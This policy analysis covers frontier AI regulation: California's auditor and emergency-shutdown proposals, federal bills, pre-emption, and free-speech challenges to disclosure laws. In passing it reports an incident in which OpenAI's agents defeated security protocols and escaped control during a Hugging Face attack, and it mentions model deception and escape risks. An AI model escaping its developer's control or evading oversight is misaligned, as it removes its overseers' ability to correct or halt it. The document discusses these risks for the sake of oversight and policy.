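California has set standards for AI auditors without requiring developers to hire them. SB 813, which Newsom signed in September 2026, creates "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes it as a voluntary framework run by the state's Government Operations Agency. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version would have had a state commission write two sets of standards, one for compliance with the law and a stricter one for best practice. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors, with rules on their independence, transparency and integrity. Since SB 53 doesn't require audits, these laws may have little effect on frontier developers until California makes audits mandatory,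 as Illinois has.

Auditors may find it hard to stay independent because very few companies build frontier models, so an auditor who loses one client may struggle to find another. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The article also describes the recommendations that Newsom released in November 2026. His expert panel proposed licensing auditors and revoking the license of any that lacked independence or expertise. It also suggested that state officials might assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose.

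Good evidence for assigning auditors comes from a different industry. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired and paid the firms that measured their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the legal limit, and their factories then polluted less. AI audits would be harder to check than chimney emissions, which anyone with the right instrument can measure again, because two competent testers may disagree about whether a model is dangerous.

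Auditors also need access to more than the company chooses to show them. METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack covered only 18 days and left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The November recommendations would give auditors enough access to assess models continuously and have them send unredacted findings to state regulators, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Regulators could then see conclusions that a company had removed from the public version.

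Anthropic has tried a different arrangement using embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the company has begun working with such evaluators, and he wants Congress to require them. Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, so his account of their access is not independent. An embedded evaluator might notice that staff had skipped a test long before a yearly auditor did. But a company that hosts evaluators voluntarily can remove them, and evaluators who share an office with the staff may find it harder to criticize them.

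There may be few people competent to do this work. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that Illinois's start date gives the field about a year and a half to build expertise. Many of the existing specialists know one another. Of the people who contributed to or advised on the Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and her colleagues, one has since moved to Anthropic, one to OpenAI and one to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' incident reports. Strict conflict-of-interest rules could exclude much of the available talent, at least in the first years.

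Even a competent, independent auditor depends on the quality of the tests. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argues that frontier AI is exposing the limits of today's testing systems. A clean audit in 2028 may therefore show that a company ran the tests it promised but provide little evidence about dangers that nobody yet knows how to test for.

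### Powers to demand information and stop a model

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to evaluate the model, and require access to it, including its source code. If the evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern about systemic risk, the Commission can order the provider to reduce the risk. Where necessary, it can also restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that disobeys or supplies misleading information.

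These powers would have helped California's Attorney General, whose subpoena to OpenAI produced blog posts and redacted messages, according to the state. But the European powers mainly concern models on the European market, so the Commission probably could not use them to stop a San Francisco company from testing an unreleased model.

The recommendations from Newsom's review would cover more of a company's internal work. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) started the review in September, citing apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI and agents that defeated companies' security protocols. Random Lengths News reports that the experts proposed that the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing at every stage, including training.

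Some of the other recommendations would revive provisions of SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, that SB 53 lacks. Developers would have to show that they can shut their models down, and contractors and former employees would gain whistleblower protection. The deadline for reporting a critical safety incident would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. A new rule would require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Outsiders could then see whether a company was approaching recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors, and the state could limit the practice.

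None of this is law. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra told CalMatters that he would move quickly on incident reporting and "real shutdown authority".

The table compares California's proposed power to stop a model with the European one and three proposals in Congress. The last column describes how each might have applied to the Hugging Face attack.

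| Law or proposal | Who could stop a model | Condition | Would it have covered the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | When necessary and appropriate | Doubtful, since it began in an internal test |
| California's recommendations | State officials, with court review afterward | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control | Possibly, if officials had known in time |
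| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Probably not |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | An incident outside structured testing | Doubtful, for the same reason as in the EU |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Federal government | Serious and immediate danger | Unclear until the sponsors publish a full text |

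Under California's proposal, officials could issue an order first and defend it in court later. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate the incident and update its safety guidance. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that the published summaries of California's proposal and the SAFE AI Act do not specify what evidence would establish an emergency. Without such criteria, an official might hesitate during a real emergency or overreact to a false alarm.

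A power to stop a model has to work quickly, because the attack on Hugging Face was over in about two and a half days. Requiring a court's approval first need not make the power useless, since judges can grant urgent orders within hours. Late detection is a more serious problem, because OpenAI did not realize it had lost control of its agents until Hugging Face told it. No official could have ordered a halt in time without better monitoring and faster reporting, so the 48-hour deadline and the duty to test shutdown procedures are at least as important as the power itself.

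### Federal proposals

The only federal agreement so far is voluntary. The Associated Press reported that six technology companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Tam notes in *United States* that the administration has largely preferred voluntary, industry-led safeguards. The accord addresses the lack of outside checks, but nobody can enforce it. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that a single company abandoning its promises would be enough to endanger the public.

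Anthropic has also given members of Congress a draft bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarizes. The bill would require the largest developers to test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each company and its models, and would have to report an imminent danger within 72 hours. This would give federal officials information that does not depend on the company's own account.

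The draft's power to stop a model is narrow. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and meet the damage threshold in the table. Baker Botts observes that no incident disclosed so far has caused harm on that scale. The test concerns foreseeable harm, so the government could act before a catastrophe. Only the Commerce Department could seek a suspension, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., that a catastrophe was close.

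On 30 November, Amodei published an outline for legislation that seems to go further. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the state could block a model's training or use if its abilities passed certain limits without matching improvements in safeguards. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to help build its successor. Anthropic itself plans to try a 14-day wait. Companies would remain liable for harm under existing law even if they complied with the new rules.

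Members of Congress have several competing proposals:

- **The AI Kill Switch Act.** Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Companies would have to keep the ability to shut their systems down. Defying an emergency order could lead to penalties of $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). But the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and excludes incidents that occur during structured testing.
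- **The SAFE AI Act.** Its three sponsors, from both parties, have published only an outline. It includes safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).
- **The FRONTIER Act.** This is another bipartisan bill on oversight of frontier AI. Bureau of AI reports that an updated version would create an Office of AI Security, cover model deception in incident reports and introduce civil penalties for near misses.

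Penalties for near misses could discourage companies from reporting them. The bill would work better if it punished a company for hiding a near miss and treated an honest report leniently, as American aviation rules do.

Some campaigners want the government to write the standards. In a letter to Senate leaders in September, ARI (2026) and other groups argued that transparency would "continue to fall short" without binding federal standards, and asked for mandatory independent audits. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a common scale of hazard levels, modeled on those for nuclear sites and laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level would require its own safeguards, and examiners inside the companies would check them. Such a scale would solve the main problem with Illinois's audits, because a company could no longer pass by setting itself an easy test.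 Choosing the levels would be hard, though, because scientists still disagree about how to measure the dangers.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further, with a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

### The case against going further

An audit costs about the same for a smaller company as for a very large one. If a full yearly audit cost $5 million, that would be 1% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, but 0.01% for one with revenue of $50 billion. Startups below the threshold would pay nothing, so the burden would fall mainly on companies that had just grown large enough to challenge the leaders. Anthropic's draft would cover some companies earlier, because it also applies to those that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, whatever their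 revenue.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, made the argument about competition more forcefully in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article on a partisan website. He said that regulation for companies that can afford armies of lawyers lets established firms write the rules and then shut others out. Anthropic drafted its own bill, which gives the criticism some force. But because of the revenue threshold, the criticism applies less to audits than to a licensing system that would cover every developer.

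Le Pogam also objected that Amodei said much about making AI trustworthy but nothing about the officials who would have the power to stop it. This objection is the best argument against broad emergency powers. A government could use a stop order to punish a company that had criticized it or to help a favored competitor, and even a mistaken order could do damage if hospitals or banks relied on the model. Anthropic's draft limits this danger by requiring a judge's approval, and California's recommendations by letting companies seek a temporary injunction. California's version would let officials act faster, but a company could lose several days of business before a court corrected an abusive order.

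Opponents of regulation also worry about China, and Trump has argued that rules should be lighter because China could catch up. Amodei accepts that the race is close. Freedom Bunker cites his estimate that the leading American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A 90-day wait could use up between a quarter and a half of that lead if it delayed a new model by the full 90 days. The real delay would probably be shorter, since researchers could keep working with older models in the meantime. Amodei proposes tightening controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, so that American companies can go more slowly without losing their lead. The waiting period therefore depends on a foreign policy that may change with each administration.

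These objections apply much less to audits and faster incident reports than to waiting periods and stop orders. An audit does not delay a release, and receiving a report does not give an official the power to close a company. Lawmakers could require audits and faster reports while they work out who should hold emergency powers and what evidence would justify using them.

### Federal efforts to override state laws

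Under the doctrine of pre-emption, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject. A federal "floor" sets a minimum that states may exceed, while a "ceiling" prevents them from requiring more. For example, if Congress required an audit every three years, Illinois could keep requiring yearly audits under a floor but not under a ceiling.

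The Senate rejected a ban on state AI laws in July 2025. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department, by executive order, to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order alone cannot cancel a state law. Lieu's office said the next day that only Congress can create a national framework that pre-empts state laws.

Several federal bills would limit state regulation of AI developers to some degree. According to Broadband Breakfast, the FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. These are the main subjects of California's, New York's and Illinois's laws. The bill's effect on existing state laws would depend partly on how courts interpreted "new". Its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, has since proposed a version that would keep more protective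 state laws and override weaker ones, but she has not published the text.

Anthropic's draft bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. According to InfoCom, Amodei's later outline makes the federal rules a minimum that states may exceed. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act also want a federal minimum. Lieu is open in principle to overriding state laws but says he would reject a bill that barred states from exceeding federal standards.

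Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that they will have 56 of the 100 senators and at least 250 representatives. They would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes most bills require in practice. To override a Trump veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks narrower measures such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection might attract that much support.

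The same numbers make a ceiling hard to pass. Trump can veto strong federal rules, and Democrats can vote down a bill that removes state rules without replacing them. The state laws will probably survive for the next two years unless the two sides make a deal or a court strikes them down.

### Whether forced disclosure violates free speech

The First Amendment protects people and companies from being forced to speak as well as from censorship. A law that makes a company publish something therefore needs a justification, and how strong that justification must be depends on the kind of speech. Lawfare notes that the outcome of a case against a transparency law can depend on which legal test the court chooses. The table gives the three main tests, some of which are named after Supreme Court cases.

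| Test | When courts use it | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* (1985) | The law requires purely factual, uncontroversial information about a product or service | The rule is reasonably related to a substantial public interest and is not unduly burdensome |
| *Central Hudson* (1980) | Other rules about commercial speech | The rule directly advances a substantial interest and is no broader than necessary |
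| Strict scrutiny | The law forces a company to say something that is not commercial speech | The interest is compelling and the rule is narrowly tailored to it |

States often win under *Zauderer* and usually lose under strict scrutiny, so companies try to show that a disclosure law requires them to state opinions instead of facts.

X Corp., Elon Musk's social media company, succeeded with this argument in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). A California law, AB 587, required large social networks to report to the state whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation and similar categories. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, said the requirement forced companies to express a view on politically contested questions. It applied strict scrutiny and found the reporting rules probably unconstitutional, partly because the state could have asked for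 less, such as whether companies moderated a category of content, without making them define it. California later settled the case and agreed not to enforce those rules.

Musk's AI company, xAI, has made a similar argument against California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that xAI accuses the state of compelling speech in violation of the First Amendment. xAI also argues that the law violates the Fifth Amendment's protection of property by forcing the company to reveal trade secrets.

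On 4 March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). xAI appealed, and three Ninth Circuit judges heard the case on 18 November. According to Atkins, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (2026), they seemed skeptical of xAI's position and mentioned recent Ninth Circuit rulings that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. The court had published no decision by 28 November (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026). Judges' questions at a hearing are only a rough guide to how they will rule, and this appeal concerns only whether to block the law while the case continues.

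AB 2013 is easier to defend than AB 587 was because the sources and size of a dataset are facts about a product, which a developer can describe without taking a political position. The Knight Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* argues that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products. Support for California from a free-speech organization weakens the claim that such laws threaten free speech.

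SB 53 would be a harder case. A model's release date and intended uses are facts, but a company that explains how it judges catastrophic risk is also giving an opinion. In another 2024 case, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit blocked a California rule that required online businesses to report on how their services might harm children, partly because it forced them to give opinions about harmful content. A developer could argue that its safety framework is like those reports. The state could answer that the framework concerns a product's dangers and the company's own precautions, and that preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest under any test. It would be less clear whether SB 53 is narrow enough, since every framework must cover ten topics.

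Rules about conduct are less vulnerable to this argument. Requiring a company to isolate a dangerous test from the internet doesn't control what the company says, though a developer might claim that the model's code is itself speech. A broad victory for xAI could therefore push lawmakers toward the direct safety rules that California and New York gave up. Lawmakers could also keep disclosure rules and require more facts, such as test scores and incident counts, which would be easier to defend in court and easier to compare than a company's opinion of its own risks.
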